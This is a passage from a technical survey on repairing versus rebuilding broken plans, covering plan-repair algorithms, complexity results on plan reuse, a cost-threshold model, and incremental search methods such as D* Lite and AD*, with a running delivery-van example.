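Both programs would send the driver next door, but Rewrite, Zaidins and colleagues' name for an algorithm by Höller and others, would not. It creates a new planning problem in which the surprise is an effect of the last action, so ringing the bell reveals an empty house. The new plan must begin with exactly the actions the driver has already taken, and the methods must be able to produce the whole sequence. Neither method has the driver park, ring the customer's bell and then go next door, so Rewrite finds no repair.

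Rewrite can, however, reinterpret what the agent has already done. If a third method were to park, ring the bell and leave the parcel in the porch, Rewrite could treat the driver's first two actions as the start of that method, so the driver would only have to leave the parcel. The other programs restart a failed task from the beginning, so they would have the driver park and ring again. Which behaviour is better depends on what the methods are for. Rewrite's strictness is useful if they describe a safety procedure whose steps must not be mixed with those of another.

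SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER also use different tests for whether a plan is broken. The company might let drivers leave a parcel with a neighbour only if the customer has agreed. If the customer withdraws consent before the driver starts, each action is still physically possible, so IPyHOPPER finds nothing to repair. SHOPFixer also checks the conditions attached to methods, so it looks for another way to deliver the parcel. Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFixer can, and some that SHOPFixer can't.

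The programs were tested on 70 planning problems about satellites, planetary rovers and a factory filling orders (Openstacks). Each problem was run 50 times, with one random disturbance per run and a limit of 300 seconds.

| Problems | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Repaired all | Repaired all, and was usually fastest | Repaired 60–85% |
| Rovers | 35 failures, 3 by running out of time | 97 failures, 78 by running out of time | 99 failures, 2 by running out of time |
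| Openstacks | Repaired all | Repaired nearly all, and the rest ran out of time | Repaired all, but was slowest |

IPyHOPPER was generally faster on easy problems, where it saved time by not recording links. SHOPFixer did better on hard problems because it could skip irrelevant decisions. On the last rover problem, SHOPFixer repaired every plan, while IPyHOPPER repaired 36%.

Rewrite's failures on the rover problems mostly had a different cause. It nearly always finished its search and proved that no repair existed under its stricter definition. In one satellite problem, for example, an instrument lost its calibration just before an observation. The methods never allow two calibrations without an observation between them, so Rewrite couldn't recalibrate the instrument, but the other two programs did.

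The speed comparison is less fair to Rewrite than to the others. Zaidins and colleagues include developers of SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER, but they wrote their own version of Rewrite because no working one was available. They warn that Rewrite's original developers were aiming for a clean definition and had not yet worked on efficiency.

### Speed, similarity and promises

In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) tested whether a repair method that saves computation also keeps the new plan similar to the old one and helps the agent keep its promises.

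Three approaches to replanning can be written as versions of one planning problem. When the agent replans from scratch, it is not penalized for departing from the old plan. When it tries to stay close to the old plan, it is penalized for each old action it leaves out. When it tries to respect commitments, it is penalized for each promised result it fails to deliver, but it can use any actions to deliver them. Because one planning framework can handle all three versions, differences between the plans come from the agent's aims and not from differences between programs.

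In tests set in an automated warehouse, the three aims led to plans of very different quality. Talamadupula and colleagues conclude that optimizing any one of these aims in place of another makes the result worse by the measure the agent cares about.

In the delivery round, for example, suppose the driver has told the customer at F to expect the van within 65 minutes. The van would arrive at 72 minutes under the more similar plan, breaking the promise, but at 64 minutes under the plan with twice as many changes. Searching for a similar plan can also take longer than planning from scratch, because the planner has to keep track of the old actions. In Talamadupula and colleagues' version, this can double the number of actions in the problem description.

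Similarity to the old plan is still worth pursuing for its own sake when the amount of work depends on how many actions differ. Talamadupula and colleagues mention a human supervisor who needs an explanation for each change, and an agent with an incomplete model of the world that has to recheck whatever it changes.

In *Plan Commitment*, Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023) compare the objects that two plans use, such as vehicles and booked equipment, instead of the actions, to try to capture the effects on other agents more closely. A van might be due to load at bay 1 when the forklift there breaks down. It could use a spare forklift at the same bay or move to bay 2, which a colleague has booked. If each repair replaces one loading action, both have a distance of two from the old plan, but only the move to bay 2 disrupts the colleague.

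In Babli and colleagues' experiments, repairs chosen by this measure caused fewer avoidable changes to other agents' plans than replanning or stability-based repair did. When changes were unavoidable, the other agents lost less time. The measure also requires little communication, because agents share only which resources they plan to use. Talamadupula and colleagues penalize broken promises directly, which requires agents to tell each other what they are relying on. But a promised arrival time isn't a resource, so a measure based on resources alone wouldn't reflect that the parcel for F was late.

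## Whether to repair a plan or start over

In most of the tests described so far, repairing a plan took less computation than replanning from scratch. But Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that in the worst case repair is no easier than planning from scratch, even when little has changed, and that keeping as much of the old plan as possible can make repair harder. An agent therefore has to compare the two options case by case.

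### Why keeping more can take longer

Nebel and Koehler use the planning language that Bylander studied and ask how hard it is to decide whether some plan for the new problem keeps at least k actions of the old plan. In general this is PSPACE-complete, like planning from scratch. It is at least as hard as planning from scratch because that is the special case where the old plan is empty and k is zero. It is in PSPACE because a program can try every choice of actions to keep and every way of filling the gaps while storing little more than the current state.

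Nebel and Koehler proved that, for one class of planning problems that are easy to solve from scratch, keeping as many old actions as possible is NP-complete. Their proof turns the problem of satisfying a logical formula into a repair problem. Each variable in the formula has two tokens, one marked "true" and one marked "false". The old plan destroys all the tokens and then turns on a row of switches. The new goal requires the agent to inspect the tokens while all the switches are on. It must find at least one token for every variable, and every clause of the formula must have a token that satisfies it.

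Planning this from scratch is trivial. The agent leaves both tokens for every variable alone, so every clause has a token that satisfies it. But if the formula has m variables and the agent may drop only m of the old actions, it must use all m drops to spare one token for each variable. The surviving tokens form an assignment of true and false, and the repair works only if that assignment makes the formula true. The agent can't avoid this by inspecting the tokens before it destroys them, because each switch turns on only once and the old plan turns on all m + 1 of them at the end, which is more actions than the agent may drop. With 20 variables, the old plan has 61 actions and the agent must keep 41, which leaves about a million ways to choose which tokens to spare.

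The problem stays NP-complete even if the old and new goals differ by a single fact. Nebel and Koehler show this by adding an action that makes one new fact true once the agent has met all the other new requirements, then adding only that fact to the old goal. They found no such example for measures that ignore the order of actions, such as Fox and colleagues' distance.

Repair isn't guaranteed to be faster than replanning even when it is free to discard old actions. A method that could always quickly adjust a plan when the goal gained one fact could also be used to plan from scratch. It would start with an empty goal and an empty plan, then add the facts of the real goal one at a time. The delivery round would take seven adjustments, one for each parcel and one for the van's return to the depot. So wherever planning is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard, these single adjustments must also be hard relative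 to the size of the problem.

Nebel and Koehler conclude that people reuse plans for two purposes that need different methods. To save time, a planner should keep only the parts of the old plan that help it. To limit disturbance, keeping more of the plan is worth some extra computation. Kambhampati and Hendler had said that their repair program, PRIAR, modifies plans minimally. Nebel and Koehler object that PRIAR chooses what to keep in polynomial time, whereas finding the largest reusable part is PSPACE-hard. They consider PRIAR's method a sensible shortcut for saving time, but not a way to minimize change.

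### Finding an old plan to reuse

An agent with a library of stored plans also has to find one that fits. To do this, it must match the objects in the old problem to those in the new one, so that a plan for stacking blocks A, B and C can serve for blocks P, Q and R. Nebel and Koehler proved that finding the match with the most goals in common is NP-hard. If each object is a dot and each goal is an arrow between two dots, a perfect match exists only if one network of arrows appears inside the other, and checking for this is a known NP-complete problem.

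Matching a stored plan to a new problem is easy when the goal is a single stack of blocks, because the order of the stack leaves few possible matches. It becomes NP-hard when there are several stacks. Since some plan for rearranging blocks is easy to find, looking for the best stored plan can take longer than planning from scratch.

Nebel and Koehler tested two plan-reuse systems, SPA and MRL. SPA's general matching method tries all 40,320 ways to pair eight blocks with eight others. Matching and adapting a plan never took longer than planning from scratch when all the blocks started on the table in both the stored and new problems, but adapting a plan could take more than five times as long as making a new one when some blocks started in stacks.

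With MRL, reusing a plan was always slower than planning from scratch on blocks problems, but it saved time on email tasks. Planning and adapting took about as long in both cases, so the difference came from matching. Matching was faster for email because a message can't stand in for a mailbox, which rules out most pairings, whereas any block can stand in for any other. The tests covered few kinds of problem, and Nebel and Koehler left out the special rules for blocks that would have made SPA faster.

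Matching is less of a problem for an agent that is repairing the plan it is carrying out. The driver at C already knows which parcel is which and doesn't need to search a library. Reuse can also work well when similar problems reliably have similar solutions. Nebel and Koehler give the example of manufacturers, who plan the production of a new part by modifying the plan for a similar one.

### When reuse is provably easy

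An old plan can be useless even when the problem has changed only slightly. Suppose a driver planned yesterday to give all six parcels to a courier who was passing every address anyway, and today the courier is ill. Only one fact has changed, but the old plan contains nothing about routes, so the driver has to plan the whole round. Liberatore's *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* uses the same idea in a proof. The proof starts with any hard planning problem and adds an action that achieves the entire goal but requires a certain fact to be true. If that fact was true yesterday and is false today, with no way to make it true, the old one-step plan is useless and the hard problem remains. In another version of the proof, the one-step plan is the only plan that worked yesterday, so storing a different plan would not have helped.

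Storing more than a plan can help. Liberatore proved that if only a fixed number of facts can change, a table of reasonable size is enough to decide quickly whether the new problem has a plan. For example, if at most two of the 34 facts in the delivery round's starting state change, there are 596 possible starting states, and someone could solve the problem for each one in advance. Filling in the table may take an enormous amount of computation. If there is no fixed limit on the number of changes, no table or plan library of reasonable size is enough in general, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is wrong.

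De Haan and colleagues looked for restrictions that would make reuse easy. In their basic version of the problem, the old plan stays in one piece and the agent adds steps before and after it. They found that limiting the number of added steps is not enough, because the agent may still have many actions to choose from. With 1,000 possible actions, there are a billion ways to choose three steps.

Limiting which actions the agent may add makes the problem tractable. The running time can grow steeply with the number of allowed actions, but it grows only polynomially with the rest of the problem. From a given starting point, the state the agent reaches depends only on which actions have taken effect and the order in which they last did so, so five allowed actions can lead to at most 326 states, however often the agent repeats them. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this could make recovering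 from a failure tractable if limited resources leave the agent few available actions.

The result also holds if the agent keeps only an unbroken stretch of the old plan, but it fails if the agent can insert steps anywhere in the middle. The problem is then hard even if only one action is available to insert, because the agent must still choose where to put each copy. There are over two billion ways to place five copies of one action in a 200-step plan.

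### A threshold for repair

These proofs concern the worst case, so the driver at C can't use them to decide what to do. Tewari proposes a decision rule for particular cases, derived from a mathematical model rather than from experiments on agents. Tewari ran more than a million numerical checks of the mathematics, but these don't test whether its assumptions fit real agents. Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possibly holding investments that the paper's themes could affect.

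The model describes a broken plan with these quantities:

- The *depth of damage*, d, is the share of the remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken action.
- The *repair cost*, c_R(d), is the computation and delay that repair takes. It rises with depth.
- The *replanning cost*, c_P, doesn't depend on depth.
- The *quality gap*, Δ(d), is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one. It also rises with depth.
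- The *price of change*, σ, is what the agent loses for each action that differs between the old plan and its replacement.

Write V for the value of the best new plan, and D_R(d) and D_P for the number of actions that repair and replanning change. Then

value of repairing = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σD_R(d)

value of replanning = V − c_P − σD_P.

V cancels when the two are compared, so repair is better when

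c_R(d) + Δ(d) + σD_R(d) < c_P + σD_P.

The left side starts at zero and rises with depth, while the right side is constant, so they can cross only once, at a threshold d*. The agent should repair the plan if the damage is shallower than d* and replan if it is deeper.

Tewari's baseline has 30 remaining actions. Replanning changes 24 of them at a cost of 3. Repair changes 7.5d actions at a cost of 6d^1.2, and the quality gap is 8d^1.5. The table compares the total losses with no penalty for changing actions and with a penalty of 0.25 per changed action.

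| Depth of damage | Repair, free change | Replan, free change | Repair, price 0.25 | Replan, price 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.59 | 3 | 1.96 | 9 |
| 0.32 | 2.98 | 3 | 3.58 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 5.44 | 3 | 6.38 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 7.77 | 3 | 8.99 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 10.31 | 3 | 11.81 | 9 |

The threshold is therefore just above 0.32 when there is no penalty for change and just above 0.65 when the penalty, σ, is 0.25. If σ is above about 0.67, repair is better at every depth, because even at a depth of 1 its total of 14 + 7.5σ is less than the total of 3 + 24σ for starting over.

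The agent can also give up. In one version of the baseline, a new plan is worth 40 before penalties, and abandoning the task, perhaps by passing it to a person, is worth 30. When the penalty rate for change is above about 0.29, replanning is worth less than 30, so the agent should repair shallow damage and give up if the damage is deep.

Tewari chose the baseline figures for illustration, and the thresholds depend on them. Halving the quality gap, for example, raises the free-change threshold from 0.32 to about 0.40. The model also assumes that replanning always finds the best plan, which favours replanning because a real planner may return a worse plan or none at all.

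### How far the damage spreads

The number of actions that one break puts in doubt varies with how the plan's actions depend on one another. In a single chain of n actions, the average is (n + 1)/2, or 15.5 for a chain of 30. If the same 30 actions form three separate chains of ten, a break can't spread beyond its own chain, and the average falls to 5.5.

For a plan of any shape, the average is 1 + R/n, where n is the number of actions and R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through others. The single chain has 435 such pairs and the three chains have 135 in total, so the averages are again 15.5 and 5.5.

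Repair is the better choice more often in the three chains than in the single chain. If changing the plan carries no penalty, the baseline threshold is 0.32, so repair is better when the damage reaches at most nine of the 30 actions. This is true of only the last nine breaks in the single chain, but of 27 breaks in the three chains, all except those at the start of a chain. With a penalty of 0.25, repair is better for 19 of the 30 breaks in the single chain and for all 30 in the three chains.

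Counting dependent actions can exaggerate the damage, as the detour through E showed. When the road from C to D closes, all four remaining drives are broken or depend on the broken one, so the depth is 1. With free change, the driver would replan under the model, even though three of the four drives are still usable.

Measuring the depth also takes effort, so it is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. Suppose changing the plan carries no penalty and the depth is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5. Without measuring, replanning loses 3 and repairing loses about 3.5 on average. An agent that measures first can repair at 0.2 and replan at 0.5, which reduces the average loss to about 2.3, so it should measure if the effort adds less than 0.7 to the loss. If the depth were either 0.5 or 0.8, measuring would be wasted effort because replanning would be better in both cases.

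### Worn plans and repeated patches

A plan can also gradually get worse without becoming unworkable. In an extended version of the model, small changes in the world make the plan less efficient, and the agent can carry on, repair it, replan or give up. Carrying on can be the best choice even though the agent would never pick that plan if it were starting over.

Suppose a delivery route is three minutes slower than the best one, and the driver has two rounds left, one today and one tomorrow. Changing the route takes five minutes. If nothing else will change, a new route saves six minutes over the two rounds, so it is worth making. But if there is an even chance that tomorrow's roadworks will make the new route as slow as the old one, the expected saving is only 4.5 minutes, and the driver should keep the old route.

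Frequent disruption therefore gives this driver more reason to tolerate a poor plan, because a new one wouldn't last long. Tewari proves this for two periods. Over an unlimited number of periods, the result held in 22 of 25 randomly chosen settings, but there is no general proof.

Tewari assumes that each repair since the last complete rebuild makes the plan slightly more awkward to carry out, and calls the total added awkwardness *patch debt*. For example, the repair at C leaves the van driving through E twice.

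For example, suppose a regular route is disrupted every ten rounds. Each patch makes all later rounds one minute slower until the dispatcher rebuilds the route, and a rebuild takes 80 minutes more than a patch. Rebuilding every time adds 80 minutes per disruption. If the dispatcher patches three times and then rebuilds, the slower rounds add 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 minutes and the rebuild adds 80, for a total of 140 minutes over four disruptions, or 35 per disruption. Three patches is the best number, since patching twice before rebuilding averages about 37 minutes and patching four times averages 36. If the dispatcher never rebuilds, the delay per round keeps growing.

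Patching forever can be optimal if patch debt levels off before it outweighs the extra work of a rebuild. The model omits the possibility that some repairs tidy up a plan and reduce the debt. A dispatcher would therefore need to record how much patched routes slow down before setting a limit on repairs.

### Plans that nobody else relies on

The penalty for changing a plan strongly affects these thresholds, so it matters where that penalty comes from. Researchers had justified keeping a plan's structure by pointing to the burden of rescheduling, existing commitments and the need for users to accept the new plan. In a short paper in the 2005 *Poster Session* of ICAPS, a conference on automated planning, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argue that all of these come from other agents whom the planner's model leaves out.

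In Cushing and Kambhampati's example, Romeo is travelling to Los Angeles for a conference when the hotel burns down and the conference is cancelled. The journey may still be worthwhile if Romeo has arranged to meet Bob there, but otherwise it is pointless. A planner that tries to preserve the old plan would keep the journey in both cases. Cushing and Kambhampati would instead make meeting Bob a goal, assign it a value, and have the planner start from scratch. The new plan might keep the journey so that Romeo can meet Bob, or cancel it if the drive and a new hotel cost more than the meeting is worth.

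Starting over doesn't help if the planner's model is wrong. If an agent's car won't start and its model still assumes that it will, a new plan may begin with starting the car. The agent has to record that it can no longer drive this car before it plans again.

Tewari states the claim about other agents mathematically. If changes carry no penalty, the threshold falls to zero as the replanning penalty does. In the baseline, reducing the replanning penalty from 3 to 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 0.024, which is less than one action in 30, so the agent replans after every disruption. With a penalty of 0.25 per change, the threshold is still about 0.48 even when the replanning penalty is zero. Tewari concludes that when replanning carries no penalty, an agent's only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it.

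The mathematics shows that some penalty for changing plans must remain, but it doesn't establish that last step, because σ could represent a penalty that falls on the agent alone. Bratman's main reason for commitment, that it saves deliberation, does disappear if deliberation takes no time or effort. Other reasons for commitment need separate tests.

One is money or effort that the agent has already spent. Kambhampati and Cushing later widened their account to include this in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, written with Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues. They describe a traveller who has paid a non-refundable fare from Phoenix to Los Angeles and has to arrive by a deadline. These commitments would matter even if nobody were waiting, but they don't require the traveller to keep the old plan. The ticket is part of the present situation and the deadline is part of the goal, so planning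 from scratch will account for both if the model includes them. Preserving the plan helps only if the model leaves something out, such as that the driver has loaded the parcels in delivery order and would have to unpack the van to change it.

The need to check a new plan is a stronger reason to repair the existing one. Talamadupula and colleagues note that an agent with an incomplete model may have to run extra simulations on whatever it changes. A planetary rover, for example, has to run mechanical and electrical checks on board before it can use a changed plan. Even if planning were instant and no one else were involved, the rover would have reason to prefer a plan that reuses actions it has already checked. Someone could defend Tewari's conclusion by counting these checks as part of the work of replanning, but replanning would then be effortless only if checking were too.

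Tewari's conclusion also depends on the planner finding the best plan every time. In Schut and Wooldridge's grid world, no other agent relied on the plans, and yet the bold agent beat the cautious one in slowly changing worlds even when planning took no time. The weakness in the planner may explain this. Holton's runner has a similar reason to keep the evening's plan, because the runner has grounds to distrust a judgement made in the morning.

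The claim that plans are worth preserving mainly for the sake of others therefore holds for an agent with a complete model, a reliable planner and no need to check its new plans. For other agents, the right remedy depends on why the plan is worth keeping. A uniform penalty on every changed action would bias Romeo towards Los Angeles even if Bob weren't there. The planner can instead include Bob as a goal and the ticket as a fact. The rover needs a penalty only on new actions, since it doesn't have to check the ones it drops. An agent with an unreliable planner could keep its plan unless the new one looks better by more than the planner's usual error.

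## Reusing earlier search instead of the earlier plan

An agent whose plan breaks can drop the plan but keep the calculations behind it, as the driver at C did by reusing the two saved driving times. The new route was as good as a plan made from scratch, unlike the 82-minute repair. To do this routinely, an agent needs a way to tell which saved figures are still right.

### Two distances for every place

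The best-known methods come from robot navigation. A robot must cross unfamiliar ground to reach a known goal, using a map divided into cells. It assumes that unknown cells are clear and follows the shortest path. Each time it detects an obstacle, it corrects the map and may need a new path. D* Lite (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) finds the new path by updating the distances calculated in earlier searches.

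D* Lite builds on A*, a standard search algorithm. A* searches outward from one end of the route, using a heuristic to guide it towards the other. If the robot can move up, down, left and right, the heuristic h can be the number of moves the trip would take with no obstacles. h must never overestimate the number of moves needed, or the search could miss the shortest path.

D* Lite stores two values for each cell s. The first, g(s), is the distance to the goal as the program last calculated it. The second, rhs(s), is the distance that the neighbouring cells now imply:

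rhs(s) = min over neighbours s′ of [c(s, s′) + g(s′)],

where c(s, s′) is the cost of moving from s to s′. At the goal, rhs is zero. This is Bellman's recursion with stored distances on its right-hand side, and "rhs" stands for "right-hand side".

A cell is *consistent* if g equals rhs. If g is higher than rhs, the cell is *overconsistent*, which means there is now a shorter route to the goal. If g is lower than rhs, the cell is *underconsistent*, because the route that gave the old distance has become longer or no longer exists.

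The inconsistent cells wait in a priority queue, and the program takes the one with the lowest key first. The key has two parts:

k(s) = [min(g(s), rhs(s)) + h(robot, s); min(g(s), rhs(s))].

The first part estimates the length of a route from the robot to the goal through s. The second part breaks ties in favour of cells nearer the goal. The search then works like this:

```
while the lowest key in the queue is below the key of the robot's cell,
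      or the robot's cell is inconsistent:
    s ← the cell with the lowest key
    if g(s) > rhs(s):  g(s) ← rhs(s)
    else:              g(s) ← infinity
    recalculate rhs for s and its neighbours
    queue the cells that are now inconsistent and remove the others
```

Each pass through the loop *expands* one cell. The search starts at the goal and works back to the robot because the goal doesn't move. Distances to the goal therefore remain correct as the robot moves, while distances from the robot's position would be out of date after one step. The robot's sensors also tend to find obstacles close to the robot, so most of the distances on the goal's side of the map don't change.

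### One blocked cell

The grid below names its cells as on a chessboard. The goal is e4, the robot starts at a1, and walls fill b2 and c2. Every move costs one. The first search expands all 18 open cells and gives these distances to the goal:

```
      a   b   c   d   e
  4   4   3   2   1   0
  3   5   4   3   2   1
  2   6   #   #   3   2
  1   7   6   5   4   3
```

The robot always moves to a neighbouring cell with a lower number. From a1 it could go to a2 or b1, and it happens to pick b1. When it reaches c1, it detects an obstacle in d1, so the program gives every move into d1 an infinite cost. The only way out of c1 is now back through b1, which makes rhs(c1) = 1 + 6 = 7. The stored g(c1) is still 5, so c1 is underconsistent and the program adds it to the queue.

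The new distance of 7 is also wrong, because the distance of 6 at b1 assumed that the robot would go through c1. Each cell's distance now depends on the other's. If the program copied the 7 into g(c1), it would next have to raise b1 to 8 and then c1 to 9. In a sealed corridor, the two numbers would keep rising for ever. D* Lite avoids this by first setting the distance of an underconsistent cell to infinity, which exposes any neighbour that relied on it.

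| Step | Cell | Key | g before | rhs before | g after | Effect on the other cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1 | [5; 5] | 5 | 7 | infinity | rhs(b1) rises to 8 |
| 2 | b1 | [7; 6] | 6 | 8 | infinity | rhs(c1) rises to infinity |
| 3 | b1 | [9; 8] | infinity | 8 | 8 | rhs(c1) falls to 9 |
| 4 | c1 | [9; 9] | infinity | 9 | 9 | none |

The robot therefore goes back through b1 and a1 and up the left side, a trip of nine moves. The program checked a1 but didn't need to expand it, because a1 also has a route to the goal through a2 and its distance of 7 was still correct.

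The update took four expansions, two each for b1 and c1. A new A* search from the goal, with the same tie-breaking rule, would expand all 17 cells that remain open. An A* search in the other direction, starting at c1 and breaking ties in favour of cells farther from the robot, would expand only the ten cells on the new path. The saving from reuse therefore depends partly on which fresh search it replaces.

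D* Lite does less work when a wall is removed than when one is added. Suppose someone removes the wall at c2 while the robot is still at c1. D* Lite gives c2 a distance of 4 and c1 a distance of 5, then stops. The stored distance at b1 is still 8, although it should now be 6. This makes no difference to a robot at c1, so D* Lite leaves b1 in the queue in case a later search needs it.

As the robot moves, the heuristic part of every key in the queue changes. Reordering a long queue after each move would take a lot of computation, so D* Lite keeps the old keys and adds a running total of the robot's movement to each new one. The old keys may be too low, but never too high. When a cell with an outdated key reaches the front, D* Lite recalculates the key and puts the cell back in the queue.

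Koenig and Likhachev proved that each search expands a cell at most twice and never expands one whose distance was already correct. The resulting path is as short as one found by searching from scratch on the same map. It may be completely different from the old path, so D* Lite doesn't protect promises that depended on the old one.

The method must also store a distance for each state it reaches. On the delivery round there are at most 256 states, because the program can treat a closed road as a change in cost instead of another fact in the state. In problems described by hundreds of true-or-false facts, the search may reach far too many states to store.

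### How much computation it saves

*Optimal and Efficient Path Planning for Partially-Known Environments* (Stentz, 1994) introduced the original D*, short for "dynamic A*". Each cell has an estimated distance to the goal and a pointer to the next cell on the way there. When a cell becomes harder to cross, D* passes the increase in distance back along the pointers until it reaches cells with a shorter way round, then passes the lower distances back.

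Stentz compared D* with a program that searched again from the goal whenever the robot found an error in its map. Both produced paths that were optimal given what the robot knew. The times below are averages over five random maps of each size and exclude the time spent on the first plan.

| Cells in the map | Replanning from scratch | D* | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 seconds | 0.26 seconds | 1.7 times |
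| 10,000 | 14.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 10 times |
| 100,000 | 10.9 minutes | 10.9 seconds | 56 times |
| 1,000,000 | 50.8 minutes | 16.8 seconds | 229 times |

D*'s advantage grows with the size of the map because the detour around an obstacle stays about the same size while the full route gets longer. A test of replanning can reasonably leave out the first plan, but a robot that never has to replan gains nothing from D*.

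In 1995, Stentz published Focussed D*, a version of D* that uses a heuristic. It was fast, but its rules were so complicated that other researchers used it without extending it. D* Lite moves the robot in the same way with a shorter program. In *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, Koenig and Likhachev compared the two with several other searches on grids of 129 by 129 cells. In one set of 500 runs, each cell had a 40% chance of being blocked. In another, the terrain was rough and some cells took longer to cross than others. The table gives the average total planning time per run, in milliseconds.

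| Method | Reuses earlier search? | Uses a heuristic? | Random obstacles | Rough terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | No | No | 302.30 | 194.13 |
| A* from the goal | No | Yes | 10.55 | 5.49 |
| A* from the robot | No | Yes | 7.29 | 4.78 |
| DynamicSWSF-FP | Yes | No | 6.41 | 6.26 |
| Focussed D* | Yes | Yes | 4.28 | 1.18 |
| D* Lite | Yes | Yes | 2.82 | 0.97 |

D* Lite was 2.6 times as fast as the better A* search among random obstacles and 4.9 times as fast on rough terrain. Stentz's largest gains were much greater, but his maps were larger and his comparison program searched only from the goal. Koenig and Likhachev point out that searching from the robot is often faster. The robot assumes unknown ground is clear, so the heuristic is exactly right in the unexplored area near the goal, and a search from the robot goes straight through it.

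Counting expansions alone would exaggerate the benefit of reusing earlier search. Among random obstacles, A* searching from the goal expanded six times as many cells as D* Lite but took less than four times as long, because each expansion in D* Lite involves more bookkeeping. In Koenig and Likhachev's 2002 tests of robots exploring and mapping an area, D* Lite again expanded far fewer cells, but in some of the tests A* read or changed fewer stored values.

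According to *Fast Replanning*, a page by Koenig's IDM Lab, these methods have also been used outside the laboratory, on a Mars rover and on the car that won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government race for driverless vehicles.

### Too little time, or too much change

D* Lite always looks for the best path, so on a hard problem even the first search may take longer than the robot can wait. Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues (2005) combined reuse with an anytime method in *Anytime Dynamic A\**. Their algorithm, AD*, multiplies the heuristic by a factor ε greater than one. This makes the search head more directly for its target, and the path it finds is at most ε times as long as the best one. While time remains, AD* lowers ε and improves the path, working only on cells whose distances are inconsistent. If the map changes, it corrects the stored distances as D* Lite does.

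In a small example, a robot plans a path across a grid, takes two steps and then detects a gap in a wall. A* expands 31 cells in total, D* Lite 27 and AD* 20. D* Lite saves four because it does nearly all of its work in the first search, when there is nothing to reuse. AD* saves more by initially accepting a path within 2.5 times the best, and it has an optimal path by the robot's third position.

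Likhachev and colleagues also tested AD* on a simulated robot arm with three joints and more than two million states. Planning time was limited to one second per step, and obstacles kept appearing in the arm's way. AD* found considerably better paths than an anytime planner that had to start again after each change, and it expanded far fewer states. Its paths were about 10% worse than those D* Lite found with unlimited time.

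Reuse can also take longer than starting again. Suppose every short route across a room passes through one gate beside the goal. If the gate closes, leaving only a long way round, the stored distances on the robot's side of the gate are all too low. D* Lite may have to expand each of those cells twice, once to set its distance to infinity and once to give it the new distance. With 100 such cells, that could mean 200 expansions, whereas a fresh A* search would expand each cell at most once.

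When changes are large, AD* therefore either raises ε to get a rougher path quickly or discards its stored search and starts again. Likhachev and colleagues let the designer define "large", but suggest considering how much of the stored search has become inconsistent and how long ago the search last restarted. Their outdoor robots used a quicker test, based on how much a simplified two-dimensional estimate of the distance to the goal had changed. The risk of a large change is greatest for machines with many joints, because one new obstacle can rule out a huge number of arm positions. Even so, the simulated arm never had to restart its search.

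Moving the goal can make all the stored distances wrong, though a designer can sometimes avoid this. A robot that maps a building always heads for the nearest unexplored cell, so its destination keeps changing. Koenig and Likhachev add one imaginary cell to the map, connect every unexplored cell to it, and make it the permanent goal. When the robot has explored a cell, the program removes that cell's connection to the goal. D* Lite can then treat each new destination as a change in costs.

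### Keeping part of a search tree

Programs that play board games often use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible future positions. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, mostly choosing promising ones but sometimes trying those it has rarely explored. It adds a new position at the bottom and estimates how good that position is, either by playing random moves from there or by using a neural network. The program then updates the average result of each move the simulation followed. After many simulations, it usually plays the move it has tried most often.

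After the program moves and the opponent replies, the current position is already in the tree if the search considered that reply. The program can make this position the new root and keep everything below it, including the averages and the number of tries. It discards the branches for moves that nobody played. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017), reuses its search tree this way.

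Suppose the program runs 1,000 simulations, of which 600 go through the move it plays. Of those, 400 continue with the reply it considers strongest and 20 with a reply it considers weak. If the opponent makes the strong reply, the program keeps 400 simulations and needs only 600 more to reach 1,000 for its next move. If it runs 1,000 new ones anyway, it has 1,400. If it keeps 40% of its simulations each turn and adds 1,000 new ones, the total levels off at 1,000/(1 − 0.4), or about 1,670.

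After the weak reply, only 20 simulations can be reused, so the program has to redo almost all the work. Tree search concentrates on the future it rates most likely, so it has the least to reuse when something unexpected happens. D* Lite is less affected by this weakness because its distances remain useful in any cell the search has covered, including cells off the planned path.

A change in the rules or costs can leave outdated results in the search tree. If a road closes, for example, the average for each earlier choice still includes simulated journeys along that road. The program could subtract them, but it would have to find every place in the tree where the road appears. Tree reuse therefore suits games well, since moves change the position but not the rules.

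### The mathematics of a corrected plan

In *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything*, Garcia Contreras, Ceberio and Kreinovich explain Eisenhower's remark mathematically. They compare how much an agent loses by following an old plan unchanged with how much it loses after a simple correction.

Let u(x, a) be the utility of action x in situation a. Both can be lists of numbers, such as the quantities a factory makes and the prices it faces. The agent expects situation ã and plans the best action for it, x̃. The situation turns out to be ã + Δa, for which the best action is x_opt. The loss from keeping the old plan is

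L₀ = u(x_opt, ã + Δa) − u(x̃, ã + Δa).

A smooth curve is flat at its highest point, so a small distance from the best action reduces utility by an amount proportional to the square of that distance. For small changes, the distance between x̃ and x_opt is roughly proportional to Δa, so L₀ grows with (Δa)².

Finding x_opt exactly may be too hard to do in time, since optimization is NP-hard in general. But the agent can estimate how far the best action has moved by solving a set of linear equations, which is easy. With one action and one feature of the situation, the correction is

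Δx = −(u_xa / u_xx) Δa.

Here u_xx measures how sharply utility curves around the planned action, and u_xa measures how much the slope shifts when the situation changes. The correction leaves an error proportional to (Δa)². The remaining loss, L₁, is proportional to the square of that error, so it grows with (Δa)⁴. Halving a small change therefore leaves about a quarter of the old plan's loss and about a sixteenth of the corrected plan's loss.

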